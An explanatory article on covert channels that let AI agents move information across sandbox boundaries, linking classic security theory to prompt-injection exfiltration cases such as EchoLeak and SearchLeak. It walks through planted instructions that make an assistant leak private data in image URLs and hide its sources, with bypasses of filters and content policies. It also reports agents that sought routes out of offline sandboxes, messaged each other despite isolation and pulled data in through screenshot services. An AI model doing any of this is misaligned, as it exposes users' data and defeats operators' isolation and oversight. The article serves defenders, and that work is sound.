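# Covert channels through an AI model's context and rendering tools

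## What does it mean for a model to carry information across a boundary?

A covert channel carries information by a route that a system's designers did not intend or permit. The term goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. AI agents raise the question in a new form. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads results, decides what to do next and calls tools, such as a command line, a browser or a search engine. Developers commonly run the agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted computer environment, and often cut the sandbox off from the internet. The model itself runs outside the sandbox, but it has to receive what the tools return, and other programs act on what it writes. It can therefore carry information across an isolation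 boundary, a line that information is supposed to cross only by approved routes.

### The parts of an agent and where they run

The model runs on an inference server, a machine that receives requests and returns the model's output. A separate program, the harness, passes text and images between the model and its tools. The context is all the input the model has when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's message, earlier exchanges, tool results, and images. To open a file or run a command, the model must write a request for the harness to do it.

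*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt to the inference server, and the model produces either a message for the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

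Codex resends the full conversation with every request, partly to keep each request self-contained and partly to support customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. If the agent reads a file in round three, Codex sends its contents to the inference server in round four and every later round. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version that lets the model continue with an understanding of what has happened so far. That version may well preserve the substance of the file after its text is gone.

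Where all this happens depends on the product. When Codex runs on a laptop, the harness and the commands run there, and the operating system limits what the commands can do. The model ordinarily runs on OpenAI's servers. Codex's cloud version runs the commands in isolated containers that OpenAI manages. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic changed the layout of its hosted agent service. At first the harness, the sandbox and the session log shared one container, so code that the model had written ran next to the credentials, and an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness out of the container and put the access tokens where sandboxed code couldn't reach them. The sandbox can run in Anthropic's cloud or, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, on the customer's own infrastructure.

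Moving the credentials out of the sandbox removed its most valuable contents. The sandbox and the model still exchange data, because the agent cannot work otherwise. The harness sends a tool name and an input into the sandbox and gets back a string of text.

### One number, followed from end to end

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Code execution tool* describes a container in which the company's Claude models can run code. Internet access is "completely disabled", and the container accepts no outbound network requests. In one example, the model saves a random number to a file, then reads it back in a later request and calculates its square. Suppose the number is 7,316 and the developer has also given the model a second tool, a command line on the developer's own computer. The number can then travel as follows.

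1. The model asks for a command that prints the file. The command runs in the container and the number appears in its output. So far nothing has left.
2. Anthropic's service collects the output and returns it as a tool result. The number has now crossed the wall of the container.
3. The tool result joins the context, and the inference server processes it with everything else there. This is a crossing from the place where the code runs to the place where the model runs. Anthropic operates both in this example. With Codex on a laptop, the same step takes the number from the user's machine to the provider's over the internet.
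4. The model writes a new tool call with the number in it. Here the number passes from material the model has read into material the model has written, and nothing in the text records where it came from.
5. The harness delivers the call to the developer's computer, where it runs with whatever permissions that computer grants, possibly including a network connection.

The container and the developer's computer were never connected, and the model carried the information from one to the other. Anthropic warns developers that files and variables do not persist between the two environments, and it suggests telling the model to "explicitly include outputs in subsequent tool calls" when one environment needs results from the other.

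A model can also carry information across a boundary without copying the original string. If it passes on only the square of 7316, which is 53,523,856, the digits 7316 appear nowhere in the second tool call, but anyone who receives the square and knows what it is can work out the original number.

### What "no network" covers

A sandbox without network access stops the code inside it from opening connections. This is useful because a malicious software package in the container cannot send data out by itself. But the restriction applies only to the code, and in the example above the code never tried to connect to anything.

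OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide to Codex's safeguards, says that Codex runs with network access off by default. The network rules cover commands and any scripts or programs they start, but web search has a separate control and stays on by default. It uses an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, so Codex does not fetch live pages from arbitrary sites. This reduces exposure to hostile content and presumably also limits who could receive information through a search. However, a search still sends a query, which the model wrote after reading the user's files, to a service outside the sandbox.

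Other tools may fall outside the sandbox. Many developers connect agents to outside services through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to a model in a standard format. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A model can easily have both an offline container and an online tool. In Anthropic's service, adding the current web search or web fetch tool to a request automatically turns on code execution, so the model reads from both the offline container and the web during the same job.

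Even if the sandbox has no network access, information may be able to leave the system, depending on what the model can read and where its output goes.

### Four terms

The model in the example is a conduit, meaning a component through which information crosses a boundary, whether or not anyone intended it. The term is neutral, and here the developer wanted the number to move and no harm came of it. Four older terms from computer security help identify when such a crossing is a problem, and what kind.

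The glossary entry *covert channel* from NIST, the American standards body, adds two conditions to the definition given at the start. The channel serves "two cooperating entities", and it breaks the security policy without exceeding the access that either of them has. Suppose a company forbids two employees to discuss a bid, and they agree that one will leave her desk lamp on overnight if the price is above a million. She may use the lamp and he may look at it, but the message breaks the company's rule. NIST's entry *covert timing channel* describes a computing equivalent, in which one program varies its own use of a shared resource so that another program notices the change in response time.

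In a *side channel*, the observer learns something from timing, size or another by-product without the sender's cooperation. For example, a burglar who sees a week's post sticking out of a letterbox concludes that the family is away, though the family sent no signal. The same physical effect can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. A slow response is a side channel if an eavesdropper merely measures it, but a covert channel if a program slows down on purpose so that an accomplice can read the delay.

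A *legitimate channel* is an approved output that can carry more information than it was approved for. Lampson's example was the bill. A program's owner has to see what the customer owes, and a dishonest program could encode some of the customer's data in the amounts. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. Most of the routes in an agent are legitimate channels. Tool results, search queries and final answers are all approved outputs, and they can carry far more information than a bill. To close one completely, a developer usually has to give up the function it serves.

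A *confused deputy* is a trusted party that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, like a hotel porter with a master key who opens whichever room a guest names. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* takes the idea from an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write to its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using for each task. A confused deputy becomes a channel when it can read things that its caller cannot, but the Tymshare incident only destroyed data and leaked none.

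### Three cases that look alike

Reports of information escaping through an agent tend to describe similar traffic. The parties behind the traffic can be very different.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate can reach the recruiter's system only through a document. It works because a model processes its whole context as a single sequence and predicts what comes next, with no built-in division between instructions and data. Engineers fixed a comparable weakness in databases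 by enforcing that division, but David C doubts that the same fix exists for language models. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage through the design of the surrounding system, for instance by giving a model that is processing a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has.

The candidate in that example wanted an interview, but an outsider can use the same weakness to ask for data if the agent can also read private files and write somewhere the outsider can look. The agent is then the sender, acting on the outsider's instructions, and the outsider is the receiver. The boundary is meant to protect the user or organisation whose files the agent can read.

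An agent may also look for a route across a boundary to finish its task, with no attacker involved. OpenAI reported such a case in its August 2026 account of the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an earlier training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents but had no internet access to fetch them, so it started trying other ways out. The agent is the sender here, and the first receiver is whatever outside service might supply the missing material. The agent mostly needs to bring information in, but it has to send a request out to get it. The boundary protects both the operator who set it and the outside services, which never agreed to deal with the agent. Screening the documents for hostile instructions would not have helped, because they contained none and the pressure to get out came from the task itself.

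The remaining case is an exchange between agents working on separate jobs. It comes closest to NIST's definition of a covert channel, in which two cooperating parties are each allowed to use a shared facility but not to communicate through it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Isolating agents protects the operator, whose test results mean little if the agents can confer, and anyone the agents might harm by pooling what they know.

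OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a fault in itself. It trains its models to divide up work through its collaboration tool, and suspects that they carried the habit into settings where the tool was off. Whether a message is teamwork or a breach of isolation can therefore depend on the configuration. The message may also stay on the company's own machines, where a firewall that monitors only the internet connection won't detect it.

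## What did earlier computer security establish about covert channels?

Lampson wrote his 1973 note about timesharing computers, on which many people ran programs on one machine. He called a program that its customer doesn't trust a *service*. The operating system can stop the service from opening the customer's other files, but Lampson noted two remaining risks. The service may do its job badly, or it may pass the customer's data to the service's owner. The customer can complain about wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

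### Lampson's list of leaks

Some of the leaks Lampson lists are direct. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to the owner's program. Others use parts of the system that were not meant to carry messages. Many operating systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. A service that can only read files can therefore send a signal by opening or closing one, and the owner's program receives it by checking whether it can write to that file. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, which another program can detect as a change in the system's speed. This signal is noisy, but Lampson noted that suitable coding will get a message through if the service has any effect on speed, however small.

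Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the operating system maintains that the service can write to and an outside program can read, including file locks. Legitimate channels are approved outputs such as the bill. He used *covert* only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the system's load. Most later writers also call the misuse of storage covert.

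Lampson first required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he considered this impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into them. The customer would calculate the bill from published rates, and the service could turn the job down. For system load, the operating system would have to hold the service to a pattern the customer had specified, perhaps by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson expected this to take substantial computing resources, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might just limit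 the channel's capacity.

### Where a model's context fits

Storage is the closest of the three kinds of channel to a model's context, which the harness maintains, tools write to, and the model later reads. The tool calls and answers that the model then writes are legitimate channels, like the bill. An agent therefore connects a storage channel to a legitimate channel, and securing only one of them covers only half the route.

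Lampson's rule about memory also applies, though in an odd way. A model's parameters ordinarily stay the same between requests, so the model alone retains nothing. The harness provides the memory by resending the earlier conversation with each request.

Lampson wanted to stop a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. In his example, the caller was the customer, who owned the data and had no reason to leak it. When an agent runs code in a sandbox, the caller is effectively the model, acting through the harness. Even if the sandbox meets Lampson's definition by returning results only to its caller, the model can then copy those results into a web search. Lampson required any program that a confined program calls to be trusted or confined. An agent's developer needs to apply the same requirement to the model that calls the sandbox and receives its results.

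Masking is harder to apply to AI agents. A customer can work out a bill from a price list, but a user who could write every search query in advance would have little need for the agent. Developers can restrict some outputs to a few fixed forms, much as Lampson restricted the bill, but limiting how much information an agent's messages can carry also makes them less useful.

### Defining the absence of a channel

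Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead defined what it would mean for information not to flow, which they called *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

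To write this as a formula, let *w* be the full sequence of commands that all the users of a system give, in order. Let *G* be a group of users and *u* a user outside it. Delete every command in *w* that came from a member of *G*, and call the shortened sequence purge(*w*, *G*). Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible *w*,

output(*w*, *u*) = output(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*)

where output(*w*, *u*) is what the system shows *u* after carrying out *w*. In other words, *u* cannot tell whether the members of *G* did anything at all.

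The definition also applies to particular commands. Goguen and Meseguer gave the example of the commands that create, change or delete a certain file. If these commands do not interfere with *u*, and the file did not exist at the start, then the system must always give *u* the same error message, that there is no such file, whatever other users have done.

The earlier example of the number 7,316 shows why this test is demanding. If the policy forbids the container from affecting the developer's computer, the test is to delete the command that printed the number, run the agent again, and compare what reaches the developer's computer in each run. If the tool call changes, there is interference, whether the original call contained the number, its square or a vague remark about its size.

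But most agents would fail the test if it covered everything they read, because they are useful only when their output depends on their input. A developer could more reasonably require that one confidential folder have no effect on the agent's web searches. Even this would be hard to establish by testing, since the formula covers every possible sequence of commands. The formula also describes a machine that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester would have to compare the probabilities of different outputs over many runs.

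A proof of noninterference also covers only what the description of the system includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their output function captured all the information a user received from the system. If the description leaves out response times, a proof based on it cannot rule out a timing channel. They excluded cases in which someone infers restricted information from information they are allowed to have.

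### Searching a design for channels

In 1983 Kemmerer proposed a procedure for finding the covert channels in a particular design, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*. The procedure works on a plain-English description, a formal specification or program code.

The analyst draws up a table. Each row is an attribute of a resource that programs share, such as a file's contents or whether the file is locked. Each column is an operation that programs can perform. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it.

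The analyst next looks for indirect reads. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of who is active, and a second operation reads only that record. The first version of the table shows no connection between the second operation and the passwords, but the record may have changed in a way that depends on a password. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column, and repeats the process until there are no more indirect reads to add.

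The same procedure works on a simplified agent that has an offline sandbox and a web search tool:

| Shared attribute | Run a command in the sandbox | Send a web search |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the sandbox | R, M | R (added in the second step) |
| Context | R, M | R, M |
| Query received by the search service | | M |

The search tool has no access to the sandbox's files, so the top right cell starts out empty. But the model writes the query from the context, and running a command can put a file's contents into the context. The second step therefore adds an R to that cell to show that the query may depend on the files.

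A row with both an R and an M marks a possible channel, which must still meet Kemmerer's minimum criteria to be usable. For a storage channel, the sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have some way to start the exchange and keep it in order. For a timing channel, both also need a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits. The first three storage criteria are fairly mechanical to check. Kemmerer wrote that finding a scenario that meets the fourth "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed".

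He claimed that the method increases assurance but does not guarantee that the analyst finds every channel. In his own example, the table he built from an English description of a small file system had no row for the answers that the system returns to a program's queries. That row appeared only when he worked from the formal specification, which had to state the answers explicitly. Program code has further side effects, such as changes to the operating system's memory tables that are not written in the code. Someone analysing an agent could just as easily leave out the search service's log of queries and miss any channel that runs through it.

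Kemmerer's group had used the method on the design of a secure network front end, a machine that handles a computer's network traffic. They found several channels, with a worst case of 5,000 bits per second and a typical rate of 20. Kemmerer expected noise to make the real rates much lower. The designers then changed the front end to block the channels or slow them down. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) later applied both the matrix and a version of noninterference to a high-level design of another real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared the two methods' strengths and weaknesses.

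### The prisoners' problem

These methods are used to find routes that a policy forbids. Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, considered a permitted route that a guard can inspect completely. He presented this case, the prisoners' problem, at a conference in 1983 and published it in 1984.

Two accomplices in separate cells have to plan an escape through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows the messages on condition that he can read all of them. He hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery, so the prisoners insist on being able to check that each message is genuine.

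The prisoners can use the means of checking messages to communicate secretly. Suppose every message has two valid forms that the warden decodes to the same text. He finds only the words he expected, but the other prisoner can tell the forms apart and learns one extra bit from which one arrived. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, called this a *subliminal channel*. He reported that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher it relied on, and that with several digital signature schemes the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

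The idea of subliminal channels came from arms control. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a system in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge. A hidden channel in those signatures would have been dangerous even if it carried only ten bits, which is enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

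A developer who reviews everything an agent writes is in much the same position as the warden. If a sender can say something in several acceptable ways, the choice between them can carry information, and ordinary prose offers such choices in almost every sentence. But the prisoners need a shared secret or convention, which they arrange in advance. Simmons showed that hidden messages can survive complete inspection, but not that two agents could come up with such a convention by themselves.

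### How much a channel can carry

If a designer finds a covert channel and cannot easily close it, its capacity becomes important. The definition of capacity comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, which *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) applied to the security of computer systems.

Let *X* be the symbol that the sender puts into the channel and *Y* the symbol that comes out. H(*X*) is the receiver's average uncertainty about *X* before anything arrives, measured in bits. H(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after *Y* arrives. The difference is the information that got through. The sender can change it by using some symbols more often than others, and the capacity is the largest value the sender can achieve:

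C = max [H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*)]

The standard example is the binary symmetric channel. Each use sends a 0 or a 1, and noise flips it to the other value with probability *p*. The sender does best by using 0 and 1 equally often, which makes H(*X*) one bit. The uncertainty that remains is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

and so C = 1 − H(*p*).

If *p* is 0.11, the first term is 0.11 × 3.184, or 0.350, and the second is 0.89 × 0.168, or 0.150. They add up to 0.500, so the capacity is 1 − 0.500, or about half a bit per use. The noise flips about one symbol in nine but removes half the capacity, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong and the sender has to add enough redundancy to correct them.

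The remaining half of the capacity is a problem for a defender because the sender can still get a message through with as few errors as desired, using the channel about twice per bit. The noise has to flip about 40 of every 100 symbols to bring the capacity below 3% of its original value. The capacity reaches zero only when *p* is exactly one half and the output is no better than a coin toss.

Developers of Multics, an early timesharing system, saw a covert channel demonstrated. One of them recalls on Multicians, a site about the system's history, that somebody typed "trojan horse" into one process and another process typed it out a little later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. A colleague pointed out that the noise would not protect them, because suitable coding could achieve similar rates through many different shared resources. The developer came to believe that any dynamically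 shared resource is a channel.

If every symbol takes the same time to send, a channel's capacity per second is its capacity per use divided by that time. In a timing channel, some symbols take longer than others, so the sender has to trade off information against time. Moskowitz and Kang note that calculating the capacity is often difficult even for simple cases.

### What the Orange Book required

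The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into requirements in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. It graded computer systems from D, for those that did not qualify for a higher class, up to A1. Systems in class B1 and above had to label data by secrecy and enforce rules about who could read and write at each level, an approach researchers have since tried to adapt for agents. Systems in B3 and above also had to meet the full requirements of a reference monitor, a checkpoint that handles every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse.

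The requirements for covert channels begin at B2:

| Class | Covert channel analysis |
|---|---|
| D, C1, C2, B1 | No requirement |
| B2 | Search thoroughly for storage channels, and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each |
| B3 | Do the same for all covert channels, including timing channels |
| A1 | Use formal methods in the analysis as well |

From B2 up, the system also had to be able to record events that might involve the use of a storage channel. The developer had to document the trade-offs of restricting the channels and state the rates of any known storage channels whose use the audit system could not detect. A system could therefore pass with channels still in it, provided the developer had looked for them and disclosed the results.

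In a separate guideline, the department considered a rate above 100 bits per second high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it. Channels with a maximum rate below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, given the likely drawbacks of slowing them further. Where possible, systems were supposed to be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

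What these rates mean depends on the size of the secret. The following times assume a 256-bit encryption key, a 16-megabyte archive (128 million bits), and a channel that runs continuously without errors:

| Rate | 256-bit key | 16-megabyte archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 41 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 4 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 15 days |

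At 1 bit per second, the archive would take four years to leak. It is reasonably safe, because somebody would probably notice the leak or replace the system before then. But the key, which may well open the archive, would leak within minutes.

The guideline set such limits only for covert channels, not for approved outputs. A 256-bit key written in hexadecimal is 64 characters long, which is shorter than many of the search queries an agent might send.

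### Short secrets

Moskowitz and Kang objected to relying on capacity alone, using the example of a noiseless channel that becomes slower with each use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on, so sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. As the message gets longer, the average rate, *n* / (2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero. Since capacity describes the long-run rate, this channel has zero capacity, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks.

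The channel in this example is too slow for long messages. If a tick is a thousandth of a second, sending 20 bits takes about 17 minutes and sending 40 bits takes about 35 years, so nobody will steal a 256-bit key this way. The other example is less reassuring, because a channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has a capacity of zero.

The argument doesn't depend on these two artificial channels. At the Orange Book's tolerable rate of 1 bit per second, a channel can leak a key in about four minutes. Some secrets are much shorter than a key. Whether a company will accept an offer, for example, is one bit. A receiver also may not need the whole message, since someone missing only 20 bits of a key can try the million or so remaining possibilities.

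Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. A system's owner specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time, and how accurately. A ten-bit message might be intolerable if it takes a second but harmless if it takes a week. They proposed no general values for these limits, which would depend on how sensitive the information is. A later work, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, similarly distinguishes systems whose security fails after a small, fixed leak from systems that fail only if information escapes fast enough for as long as the channel runs. It also questions Shannon capacity as the measure.

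A small leak is usually enough to defeat the security of an agent that handles passwords or access tokens. Limiting how much the agent can output per hour might protect a customer database, but it would do little to protect the database's password.

### Living with the channels that remain

Moskowitz and Kang argued that designers of practical high-security systems can never close every covert channel, however slow, because reliability and speed often depend on the same signals that leak information.

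Acknowledgements can create a covert channel. Suppose the rules let a low-secrecy program send data to a high-secrecy program. The sender needs an acknowledgement that the data arrived, so that it can resend them if they didn't. But the receiver can vary how long it takes to reply, and the delay can carry secret information back to the sender. Blocking all replies closes the channel, but then the sender can't tell whether the data arrived.

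Adding noise also hinders honest users. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database that accepts a low-level user's update only if all higher-level users agree. A hostile program at a higher level can signal by refusing, and the system could disguise these signals with random refusals. With one low-level user, one hostile high-level program and 13 other high-level users, their model implies that a refusal rate of one in ten per user would cut the capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. With no hostile program and all 15 users refusing at that rate, an honest update would need nearly five attempts on average.

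Moskowitz and Kang's compromise for acknowledgements was a device they called the pump. It sits between the two programs, stores each message from the low side, and sends the acknowledgement itself after a partly random delay. The delay follows the high side's recent average response time, so the low side doesn't send much faster than the high side can receive. The high side can still influence the average, but it has much less control over any single reply, so it has difficulty sending even a small message quickly. Moskowitz and Kang described the result as "quasi-secure".

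*A Survey of Covert Channels and Countermeasures in Computer Network Protocols* (2007), which covers research from 1987 to 2006, discusses similar options for networks, which are to detect channels, eliminate them or limit their capacity. Designers seldom removed every channel. In practice they searched for channels, closed those that were practical to close, slowed others and audited the rest. The Department of Defense argued for auditing on the grounds that it could usually be done without slowing the system, and that administrators who discovered a serious leak could then deal with it by other means.

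## How do images and screenshots carry information across a boundary?

A rendering tool, such as a browser or a screenshot service, turns code or markup into a picture or page. The code or markup can refer to pictures, fonts and scripts on other computers, which the tool fetches over its own network connection. The sandbox's restrictions may not cover that connection. Someone applying Kemmerer's method to an agent could easily leave out the rendering tool, because displaying an answer looks like the end of the process.

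Most filters that look for passwords or planted instructions search text, but a screenshot contains only pixels. A vision model can still read the words in the image. Information can therefore leave through the requests a renderer makes and enter through the images it returns.

### How displaying a picture sends information out

A web page normally holds the addresses of its pictures, not the pictures themselves. The browser requests each picture from the server at its address, and whoever runs that server can see the full address, including any private information in it.

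Many chat assistants display their answers in a browser, so the model can write an address that the browser will request. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains how an outsider can exploit this by planting instructions that tell the model to find private data and include it in the address of an image on the outsider's server. The user's browser sends the data out when it tries to load the image, without a click from the user. The model, which has access to the data, and the browser, which has access to the internet, are both confused deputies.

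Security researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when the blogger behind Embrace The Red reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the blog's post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In May 2023 Microsoft protected Bing Chat with a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser to limit where the page can load content from. According to the post, OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem at the time, but nearly three years later it published a paper on its newer defences. The programmer Simon Willison has 45 posts about cases of this kind on his weblog.

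### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's data, including email, stored files, internal websites and chat messages. Only people in the organisation can use it, but anyone can send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, used an email to get data out.

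An outsider sends an employee a message containing planted instructions, which the employee does not have to open. If the employee later asks Copilot about a subject the message appears to cover, Copilot may retrieve the message and add it to the model's context, alongside any private material it has found. The model follows the instructions and includes in its answer an image whose address contains some of that material. The attack could expose anything in the context: the chat history, the messages and files Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

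Copilot had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A classifier was supposed to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded theirs as though they were meant for the human recipient, and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but it recognised only some of the ways to write them.
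- The content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from unknown sites. However, its list of about 30 approved entries covered a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.
- Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee. The email told it not to mention the email.

The classifier's failure is probably the hardest to repair. Many legitimate emails contain instructions for the recipient, so Ravia considers it inherently difficult to recognise a malicious one from its wording. He proposes that defenders look instead for an *LLM scope violation*, his term for text from an untrusted source directing the model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares this to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to act for it, much as Tymshare's user did with the compiler.

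Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers published their findings on 11 June. Customers didn't need to do anything because Microsoft fixed the service itself. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration by researchers, though against a widely used product.

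### SearchLeak

A year later, another company, Varonis, found a similar way to get data out of the same family of products. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link included text for the search box, and Copilot treated that text as instructions as well as a search query.

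Copilot searches with the user's permissions, so the attack could reach email, calendar entries, meeting notes and any company files the victim was allowed to see. Varonis demonstrated it by extracting the subject line of an email. That is a small amount of data, but some services put login codes in subject lines, and a recent code may be enough to take over an account. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion was meant for short secrets like this.

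Copilot had a filter that turned any dangerous markup in an answer into harmless text, but the filter ran only when the answer was complete. Copilot displayed each answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested the image as soon as its markup appeared, before the filter removed it.

The content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the outsider's server directly. Instead, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft site with a service that fetches pictures from addresses its users supply, and that service passed the data on to the outsider. The policy had no effect on this second request because it came from Microsoft's servers, not the victim's browser.

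Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official advisory for the flaw, appeared on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published its account. It lists the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) as critical, with a base score of 6.5 out of 10, and as not exploited. Microsoft had already "fully mitigated" the problem, and customers again did not need to take any action. Microsoft did not explain in the advisory what it had changed.

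### Closing the outgoing route

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got around the content security policy through an approved service that would contact other sites. The policy restricts where the browser sends requests, but an approved server can still pass the information on. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a commentary for defenders, notes that the policy's reports can't reveal the server's request to another site. It also warns against approving a whole domain that many customers share, since an outsider may be able to rent space there.

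Varonis recommends that security teams review their lists for any site that fetches addresses supplied by users. It also recommends cleaning up a model's output as it is displayed. SearchLeak's filter did not check everything, which a reference monitor must do.

Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that catches most planted instructions, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. In July 2025 it wrote that it had deterministically blocked data theft through images after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a case. SearchLeak became public less than a year later. Even a fixed rule that works on every request it examines can miss one that is sent before the check runs or goes through an approved intermediary.

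A developer can avoid most of this by not loading remote images in a model's answers, and many office assistants would lose little without them. Ordinary links would remain, and Microsoft lists them as a separate way to steal data, although the user has to click them. No click is needed if the answer ends up in another program that automatically fetches link previews, as some messaging apps do.

A proxy server can fetch images on the user's behalf, which hides the user's network address from the site that hosts them and gives the developer a place to inspect requests. But if the proxy requests the exact URL that the model wrote, it sends any data in that URL to the site, just as the browser would have. To prevent this, the proxy has to refuse URLs that the model could have made up, for example by serving only a fixed set of images.

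Even a fixed collection of pictures leaves a small channel if an outsider can see which ones the proxy requests. A choice among 1,024 pictures can carry ten bits. Microsoft describes the smallest version, in which an outsider can see only whether an agent called a tool and so learns a single bit. The developer can close the channel by storing the pictures on a server whose records outsiders can't see.

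Tools that fetch web pages for an agent need similar rules, because their requests also contain addresses. These rules are hard to get right. Willison had admired how Anthropic designed Claude's web fetch tool to prevent such leaks, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

### Screenshots as a way back in

The picture a renderer returns can carry information across a boundary. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents limited to fetching pages obtained data through an outside screenshot service and read it from the picture. OpenAI concluded that denying agents direct internet access had not been enough, because they could still reach shared services that offered indirect routes out.

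For many jobs, such as drawing a chart or checking the layout of a page the agent has written, the renderer needs nothing from outside the sandbox, so a developer can run it there with no network connection. The renderer should also have access only to files the agent may already read. Otherwise, it could draw a confidential file into an image, which text filters would not examine.

An agent whose job is to browse the web needs a renderer with a network connection, and each site it can reach may be able to contact others. The developer can restrict the agent to certain sites and run text recognition on each screenshot, so that the usual filters can check the visible words. Text recognition will miss information hidden within an image file, as well as pictures that contain no words but still change what the model does.

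### Pictures that steer an agent

Researchers have known for over a decade that changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a vision model misread it. To find these changes, an attacker usually needs a copy of the model. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's output, adjusts the pixels slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one, and repeats this many times.

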